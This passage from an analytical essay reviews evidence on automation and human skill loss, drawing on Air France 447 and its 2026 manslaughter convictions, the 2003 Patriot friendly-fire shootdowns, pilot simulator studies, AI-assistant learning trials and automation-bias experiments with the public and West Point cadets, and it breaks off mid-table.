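The failure on flight 447 therefore lasted no longer than the longest of the others. Its pilots were also not unusual in failing to apply the official procedure. Four of the thirteen crews did not even identify the problem correctly. In a partly overlapping set of seventeen crew reports, the BEA found that many pilots had also considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation. Flight 447 differed from the other flights because the younger copilot made large, sustained nose-up inputs.

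This weakens the simplest account of the crash, that automation eroded the pilots' skill and so brought down the aircraft. The other crews also flew highly automated aircraft on which the autopilot normally handled the cruise. If they had lost skill too, that was not enough to cause a crash, though it may still have made crews more vulnerable. Most of the thirteen crews got through by holding a normal cruising attitude or descending a little. This takes restraint more than dexterity, and restraint may be hard for a pilot who has never felt how an aircraft responds at that height. Bainbridge predicted that unpractised operators would overcorrect, and flight 447 fits her prediction better than the other thirteen flights do.

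The thirteen flights also showed a weakness in how the industry judged the risk. Airbus had classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major", a category below "hazardous", because it assumed pilots had been trained in a procedure for it. Airbus knew of sixteen such incidents between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. Since none had led to a serious departure from the flight path, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the risk under control and did not notice that crews weren't using the procedure. A ministry would make the same mistake if it took a few years without a disaster as proof that its officers were checking the AI adviser's papers.

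### Acquittal, conviction and further appeals

French judges disagreed for years about whether these failures were crimes. According to a chronology from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the appeal court reversed that decision in 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both. The trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, even though they had asked for the charges to be dropped.

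On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP reporting in The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

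The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults in that chain. The court found that Airbus should have provided a message explaining the origin of the failure, and should have introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. Airbus had also underestimated the severity of the failure and was slow to inform airlines. Air France had not trained its pilots suitably and had paid too little attention to its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault certainly contributed to the deaths, though indirectly, and rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident.

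The court and the BEA investigators appear to disagree about whether the aircraft could still have recovered when the captain returned to the cockpit. Citing experts, the court said that recovery was possible at 35,000 feet, roughly the aircraft's height at that moment. The BEA had thought it was probably too late by then. A recovery procedure could have saved the aircraft at that point only if the court's experts are right.

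The conviction may not be final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier dismissal and acquittal. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Claims Journal. Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* explains that the court will not re-examine the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial. No decision was known by early October 2026.

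### Whether the pilots were deskilled

The court was deciding who was criminally liable when it used the words "solely and entirely responsible", so the phrase does not rule out an explanation based on the pilots' skill. The court's own list of faults includes missing and unsuitable training, and someone can fly badly because an employer never taught them to fly in those conditions. The ruling therefore counts against the explanation that three individuals let their skills decline, but much less against Bainbridge, who argued that designers and managers leave operators with tasks they have not practised.

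The parties also had reasons to prefer different explanations. The companies had blamed pilot error, while the French airline pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the conviction in its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). These competing interests are a reason to give more weight to the recorded flight data than to either side's summary of it.

The BEA found that the two copilots had never trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude. "Deskilled" is probably the wrong word for them, since they had never acquired the skill. The same could be true of a newcomer to a ministry that already has an AI adviser.

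The captain's case comes closer to deskilling. His training record lists a simulator exercise on stalls at 33,000 feet, part of the qualification he obtained on an older Airbus in 1990. Nearly two decades later he failed to recognise a stall at about that height. But he had just walked into a cockpit where the stall warning kept stopping and starting, and nobody had tested whether he still had the skill. After earlier events, an internal safety review at Air France had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. That suggests a wider problem, though the finding does not identify automation as the cause.

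The crash is therefore good evidence that a takeover can fail when people have had no relevant practice, don't know why the machine stopped and have little time to find out. It does little to show that years of automation had eroded an earlier skill. Airlines later changed pilot training mainly to address the lack of practice, which was a problem whether or not the skill had ever existed.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

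Flight 447's crew faced a natural hazard, ice crystals. The operators of the US Army's Patriot missiles in the 2003 Iraq war served a state and had to judge whether an approaching object was hostile, so their mistakes are a closer parallel to those of a strategic staff.

Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and its computers classify what the radar detects. The Army deployed 41 batteries in the war and its coalition partners another 13. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot bombed the radar without hurting anyone.

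The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This made some sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew might have only seconds to respond to each missile, but much less in a war where most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

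The most direct claim about lost skill comes from an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing found that the officers who controlled engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, so some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The briefing explains that the Army had stopped training for one task to concentrate on another, so the word covers more than the deskilling it suggests. An officer who joined in 1999 would never have learned to track aircraft, because the Army no longer taught it, while an older officer who had learned before the change might have lost the skill. The Army could become less capable in both ways at once. The briefing measures neither effect and was the Army's own early diagnosis, but it shows that training priorities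 can remove a skill even when no machine takes over the task. A foreign ministry that stopped sending junior staff to negotiate, because the AI adviser handled the preparatory papers well, could lose more skill than its use of the software would suggest.

### What the Patriot crews could check

A crew that doubted Patriot's classification had little other information to check it against. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appeared as icons on a screen. The system also exchanged coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them, but the Defense Science Board found that these identification systems had performed poorly and that the batteries could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The Army briefing called for better ways for air-defence controllers to speak directly to aircraft.

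The British findings on the Tornado describe several of these weaknesses in one incident. The Register (2004) reports that the aircraft's identification signal had failed. The American crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped it identify the Tornado as friendly. Better judgement might have led the crew to hold its fire, but the signal would still have been missing.

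The Patriot operator faced a practical version of what Bainbridge described as the impossible task of monitoring a computer. The operator had the authority to reject the system's answer but very little independent evidence for judging it. "Automation bias" is therefore an awkward label, since a crew whose only source of information indicates a threat may have no contrary evidence to ignore.

Some contrary evidence existed outside the battery. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, observed in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was no reason to fire at any aircraft. A good strategic staff contributes this kind of background knowledge, which comes from understanding the war rather than reading the screen. But it would help a crew only if they knew the object was an aircraft.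 If the system classified it as a missile, the absence of Iraqi aircraft would have been no reason to hold fire.

### Hawley's explanation and its rivals

In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the incidents. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The work therefore started from the view that the problem lay mainly in how the operators were thinking.

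John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives more weight to the institution's role. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked with Army air defence systems for more than 35 years. He made two criticisms close to Bainbridge's. He blamed designers and the Army for automating Patriot's control functions without thinking enough about the job this left to the operators, and he blamed training that drilled crews in routines when supervising such a system required expertise and judgement.

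If Hawley is right, giving operators a bigger role in choosing targets would not be enough. An officer with the final say but no practice in reading the air picture would either approve what the system recommended or overrule it more or less at random.

Hawley's long involvement with Patriot meant he knew the system and its crews better than an outside reviewer could, but a psychologist who studies operators may also be inclined to find the cause in how people work with machines. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases and instead traces them to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. Another case is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

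Both explanations can be true, since bad software misclassifies an aircraft and a poorly prepared crew is less likely to catch the error. But they lead to different priorities. If software was the main problem, better-trained crews would have prevented only some of the deaths, while a more reliable way to identify friendly aircraft might have prevented most of them. The Defense Science Board's findings support both explanations, since the board criticised the system's autonomy as well as its ability to identify aircraft.

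The panel also found that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for "a robust fix". Airbus and its regulators knew about iced probes before flight 447 crashed. In both cases the operators faced a failure that people elsewhere in the organisation already knew could happen. A strategic staff could be in the same position if the technical team running its AI adviser knows that the adviser handles some kinds of report badly, but the duty officer does not.

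### Missing rates and the question of net harm

Accident reports are best at showing how a failure happened. The recorders on flight 447 show the order in which the airspeed readings failed, the autopilot disconnected and the nose rose. They also show that the stall warning returned when the copilot lowered the nose, which no survey of pilots could have revealed. Investigators of a failed policy rarely have similar evidence. Even if they have drafts and minutes, these don't record what an adviser noticed.

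Like Strauch's cases, these reports are a poor guide to how often a mechanism causes harm. The BEA studied only the thirteen safe flights for which it had enough data, and left out several other known events. Crews may also have failed to report incidents that ended well. The true rate of crashes after losing airspeed readings could therefore be far below the one in fourteen found here, and nobody can calculate it from these cases.

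The Patriot figures have a similar problem. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, as well as the two friendly aircraft. On those figures, two of eleven shootdowns, or 18%, were mistakes. That rate is alarming for anyone deciding whether to trust a Patriot crew that has just fired. A pilot about to fly past a battery needs to know the share of friendly aircraft that were shot down after coming within its range. Friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone would lower that share, but accident reports do not count them.

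Neither percentage is enough to determine whether automation did more harm than good. For Patriot, one would have to know how many people the nine missiles would have killed, how many of those missiles a less automated battery would have stopped, and how many friendly aircraft its crew would have shot down by mistake. The Defense Science Board still called the system a "substantial success". That judgement is compatible with severe criticism of how the system treated friendly aircraft, because a system can save more people than it kills and still kill people whom a better design would have spared. For flight 447, one would have to consider the thousands of flights that cross the same stormy zone safely each year, and estimate how many would have run into trouble if tired pilots had flown them by hand all night.

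Accident reports also cannot show how much difference more practice alone would have made. The Air France copilots lacked training at high altitude, but they also had confusing displays and an erratic stall warning. The Patriot crews lacked both practice at tracking aircraft and reliable identification signals. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers have to test people under controlled conditions, as the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues did with airline pilots in a simulator.

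## Experiments on skill loss, from pilots to users of AI assistants

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took automation away from sixteen airline pilots one layer at a time. All the pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for American carriers, and they averaged 17,844 hours of experience. They had spent nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the courses, distances and times for a route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. In a simulator, they flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. Their copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request, but never pointed out problems.

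### Hand-flying, navigation and broken instruments

The researchers tested hand-flying under three conditions: the autopilot flew the aircraft, the pilots flew by hand with automatic thrust and the flight director's steering bars, or the pilots flew by hand using only the basic instruments. The table shows how often the pilots strayed from an assigned speed, altitude or path.

| Error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
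|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed wrong by over 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude wrong by over 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: off the descent path | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed wrong by over 10 knots | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Missed approach: speed wrong by over 10 knots | Not tested | 6% | 38% |

During the arrival and approach, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids switched off, so a skill they rarely used had lasted fairly well. The exception was the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Without the flight director, the rate of speed errors rose from 6% to 38%. (The researchers' text assigns the higher rate to the condition with the flight director, but their table and their odds ratio of 9 fit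 the condition without it.)

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. In this test they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which all sixteen had learned to do in their original training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. But seven (44%) misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six (38%) failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Four (25%) never set the final course printed on their chart, and three (19%) descended below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then didn't descend to it. Only one pilot avoided all these errors.

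The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but only eleven compared it with the other altimeters, and twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator was wrong, fifteen noticed, ten checked it against another and nine worked out the fault. Pilots who practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

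In the last test, every airspeed reading was wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose. Half the pilots set off the warning at most twice, while the others set it off four to thirteen times.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time, compared with 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew on basic instruments. One stated purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, much as governments say that AI will free officials for what matters most, but the pilots used some of the freed attention to think about unrelated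 things.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Mind-wandering had no significant relationship with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work as it happens, and lose them if they let it run unwatched. If so, an officer who reads the cables alongside the AI adviser's summary might stay in practice. But a pilot who is easily distracted could make more errors without having lost any skill. The study also had only sixteen pilots, so the true correlation for navigation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

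### From the cockpit to the staff office

Bainbridge's example of a fading skill was the operator's sense of how far to move a control. In the simulator, pilots still did well at hand-flying, which uses that kind of skill, but did worse at the thinking that accompanies it. This is worrying for a strategic staff, whose work is all thinking. An officer following a ceasefire negotiation has tasks that resemble the ones the pilots did badly: she has to remember which side has accepted which clause, work out what must happen before the next session and notice when two reports of the same meeting disagree.

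The resemblance is limited because the pilots' navigation tasks had correct answers, most of them printed on a chart. A pilot who forgets to look at the chart has lost a habit more than an understanding. Simulator experiments that define every error in feet or knots can't show whether an officer's judgement of an adversary fades in the same way.

The experiment also did not establish that the pilots had lost skill. Casner and colleagues measured *K*₁, what the pilots could do unassisted after years of automation, but had no *K*₀, a measurement from before those years. The pilots said their original training had been thorough, but nobody tested them at the time, and there was no comparison group that had spent those years without automation. Some may always have been mediocre at navigating by beacon. The estimates are also rough because there were only sixteen volunteers. Seven errors in sixteen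 attempts are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

An older experiment did have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying altogether and tested them again four months later. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls had lasted surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure. This is good evidence that cognitive skills can fade faster than manual ones. But the pilots had no practice at all, whereas an officer with an AI adviser still reads papers and attends meetings every day. Her loss might be slower, or limited to the parts of the work she no longer does.

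Manual skills don't last indefinitely either. Casner and colleagues describe the deficiencies in their pilots' hand-flying as a degree of "rustiness", consistent with Ebbatson and colleagues' (2010) study of airline pilots' handling and recent flying experience. They also warn that their reassuring result depends on pilots having mastered the skill, and might not hold if airlines reduced basic training. An agency should be equally careful about using its veterans' performance to predict how well people trained after the AI adviser arrived would cope.

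How much the machine does also matters. Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, the source of the lumberjack effect, found that harm to performance after a failure was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select the action. On that evidence, a ministry should worry less about software that collates embassy cables than about software that recommends a reply. But a typical laboratory session leaves little time for a skill to fade. These studies probably measured a poor grasp of the current situation, which a staff can rebuild if it has a few days, more than a skill lost over years.

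### Pupils and programmers who lost their assistant

Researchers who study generative AI have mostly tested people who are still learning. They can randomly assign learners to work with or without the tool and then take it away, so they don't have to guess what the users would have been able to do if they had never used it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The pupils came from about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey, which held four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group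 used neither.

GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the pupils later worked alone, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, and Fan notes that its users showed no statistically detectable deficit. However, they scored only about the same as the control group, despite their large gains in practice.

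Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so its errors may also have hurt their learning. The teachers' input could have made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers, so comparing the two tools doesn't isolate the effect of hints.

Schoolchildren are also poor stand-ins for officials. The 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), most of them professionals or freelancers, are a closer match. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it, and half could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

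Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the difference of about 0.74 standard deviations is large for such a short task. The AI group finished roughly two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the company had no obvious commercial interest in the AI group scoring lower.

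The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them on their own. Finding errors is the skill that someone supervising an AI needs most. A desk officer may learn a similar skill when her head of department sends back a draft with a faulty paragraph.

The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience, including among people who had been programming for seven years or more. These experienced programmers were still new to Trio. Diplomats and officers are in the same position when they change posts. A diplomat who moves to arms control after fifteen years in trade negotiations knows how to run a meeting but not why the last inspection agreement collapsed. If an AI adviser writes her first papers on the subject, she may miss some of what writing them would have taught her.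 Senior staff as well as new graduates therefore risk failing to acquire skills.

Other researchers have used tasks closer to office work. Shen and Tamkin cite Wu and colleagues, who found that AI helped people write things like performance reviews and welcome emails, but that the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to non-technical consultants for data-science tasks and called it an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the added ability when they stopped using it. That trial involved almost 1,000 people from the Boston Consulting Group, according to *Brainrot* (2026). In a trial with 117 people that Fan reviews, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what their writers learned.

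These are failures to gain a skill, which is less serious than losing one. The consultants could presumably still do everything they could do before.

### Answers, hints and explanations

In several trials, the people who suffered most were those who had the AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
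|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

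The twelve people in the top three rows scored about 33% on average. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. An officer could do the same with little extra time by asking an AI adviser why a neighbouring government rejected an earlier proposal and then writing the brief herself.

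But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that such differences between people can affect the results. In its second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. After losing the assistant, those who said they had used it mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. But people who had the assistant and said they never used it solved 89%. They had received no more help than the control group, so their advantage probably reflects the kind of person who declines help. The groups hadn't differed significantly on an easy pretest, so a short test beforehand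 may miss such differences.

Experiments that assign the type of help at random, such as the GPT Tutor experiment, avoid the difficulty. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people no hints, hints from human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people who saw explanations contrasting one choice with another were afterwards better at deciding alone than people who saw one-sided explanations.

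But making people do more of the work doesn't always help. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which only 12.1% of those prompted to reflect on their work revised it, against 27.5% of those who also received direct advice. A beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper can't do much with a prompt to reflect on it. The largest gain in Fan's review came from a trial that reversed the roles, with 968 people practising empathic communication while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured. Empathic communication is perhaps the skill in these trials closest to a diplomat's.

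General access to AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who had AI during a study session did better on a later test without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. According to Fan, the trial had 211 participants and the initial advantage was 0.27 standard deviations. The gains came mostly from students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text did not keep their gains once they no longer had access. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the initial advantage may not reflect learning.

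### Lower scores without lost skill

People can score lower after using AI because they give up sooner, even if they have not learned less. The fraction experiments took about fifteen minutes, which is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* attributes part of the decline to people giving up. In its first experiment, participants whose assistant had been taken away skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. Payment did not depend on correct answers, and skipping carried no penalty. An official whose minister is waiting for an answer has stronger reasons to keep trying, so this part of the effect might be smaller in a ministry.

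The size of the effect also depended on the experiment's design. In that first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, a filter that weak participants could pass only with the AI's help. When they repeated the experiment with a pretest that everyone took unaided, the gap narrowed from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant.

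Time spent on the work is another possible explanation. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But on one task the students without AI had worked for an average of 11.4 minutes and the AI users for 5.9, and people tend to remember more of what they spend longer on. If time were the whole explanation, an agency could prevent the loss by having officers spend the hours AI saves reading the files. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests this wouldn't be enough, since their two groups took almost the same time and still differed widely on the quiz.

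Some participants in these studies also use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter instructions. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The fraction experiments recruited people online and asked them not to use AI on the final problems. If people in either group ignored the request, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

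Most of these studies tested people within minutes or days, while a government needs to know what happens to skills over years. Among the trials Fan reviews, the longest delay before testing was 45 days, in an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 students. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had used traditional methods. An earlier paper, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such harm among novice programmers. Learners who had trained with an AI code generator scored 59.1% on writing code a week later, against 49.8% for those who had trained without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. That generator was much weaker than the assistants of 2026, so its users may have had to do more of the thinking.

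Checking claims is closer to an intelligence analyst's work than adding fractions is. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate while they had the AI's help, but their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined from week to week. A lasting loss of skill should also have lowered the scores at the start of each session, so the decline looks more like an after-effect that wears off between sessions. Even so, an analyst whose AI adviser failed during use would have to take over when that after-effect was strongest.

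Records from an online learning platform cover a longer period, though without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracks students' mathematics over millions of interactions in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve, and that their retention scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. A head of department sees the equivalent of the unsupervised scores, so her staff's papers could improve for nearly three years while the staff became less able to write them without AI.

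### Deskilled experts and newcomers who never learn

The evidence is stronger for failure to acquire skill. Researchers have found it in randomised comparisons of school pupils and working programmers, and in a test given 45 days later. The results support the claim that people learning something new tend to learn less if an assistant supplies the answers and they accept them. They do not show that newcomers learn less whenever they have AI, since some learned more. Accepting supplied answers is common when nothing discourages it. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those given the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could, and deadlines put junior officers under similar pressure every day.

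Evidence from competitive programming hints at who is most at risk. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except among those linked to the teams for elite contests. One possible reason is that people must perform without AI to qualify for those contests, which selects those who have used it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Few ministries test how well desk officers work without AI before promoting them. The study is observational, however, and people who rely on AI may differ from other users in ways it could not measure.

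There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they once had. The study of 747 pilots had no baseline, and Mengelkoch's pilots stopped flying completely. The best-known field study found that doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI fell after AI was introduced, but critics dispute whether lost skill was the cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar assessment. Apart from the colonoscopy study, it lists only the precedent of aviation and some small or correlational results. None of the AI trials described here took people already expert at a task, had them use AI for months and then tested them without it.

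This may be because the effect is small or because the experiment is hard to run. A pupil can learn a topic in an afternoon, but an expert's skill may take years to fade, and few employers would let a researcher withhold a useful tool from half their staff for that long. Even a before-and-after test of experienced officers would leave doubts, since they might try less hard the second time or happen to get harder cases.

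*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that avoids both problems. An organisation would give a checking tool to all its teams in random order and periodically test how well each team could find errors without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would show how scores changed for other reasons. An intelligence agency could do this during an ordinary rollout, but it would need many test papers. In the proposal's worked example, the measure of error-finding ability falls by 0.37 per period, but a single test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones measures it only to within about 0.8. The agency would therefore have to combine results from several teams or repeat the test many times to detect the decline.

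## Experiments and wargames with officers, officials and the public

Studies of officer cadets, civil servants and military planners have measured deference, meaning how readily people follow an adviser, rather than loss of skill. None had people work with AI for months and then do without it. The findings are still relevant to skill loss, because an officer who usually defers gets less practice in making her own judgments.

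### Identifying aircraft with an adviser's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 1,000 ordinary adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants judged by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

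In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in testing, perhaps because they expected a half-trained person to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine. Describing the adviser as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points for either kind of adviser. The descriptions referred only to the adviser's training, so the experiment can't show whether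 training the users would help.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to get the balance about right. They measured each person's background in AI with an index that combined quiz answers, experience with programming and AI applications, and general familiarity. In their statistical model, the chance of switching to the algorithm's answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top.

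There is little data at the top of that curve. The published coefficients imply that 16% is the prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, for which the same equation predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among people who had done worst during practice. Their accuracy after a correction from the algorithm rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

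Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because someone who accepts a good correction switches too. And most participants did little better than guessing, identifying 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, when tossing a coin would have given 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose little by accepting a second opinion.

People who were better at the task deferred less to AI. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched their answers in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The better performers also responded more to how well the algorithm had been tested. They switched about 20% of the time if it was well tested and 16% if it was not, while the weakest switched at about the same rate either way. But skill made no difference when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, whom people at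 every skill level followed about 24% of the time.

If officials behave similarly, those whose own skill has declined would defer to an AI adviser more often and care less about how reliable it is. But participants also learned from the practice rounds how well they were doing, so these differences may reflect confidence as much as skill.

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and have no obvious reason to respond differently from the public. This argument is reasonable for a Patriot crew but weaker for a planner who has a week to assess an adversary's intentions and no guide to what the right answer looks like.

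### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes as well as switching, they looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

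| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
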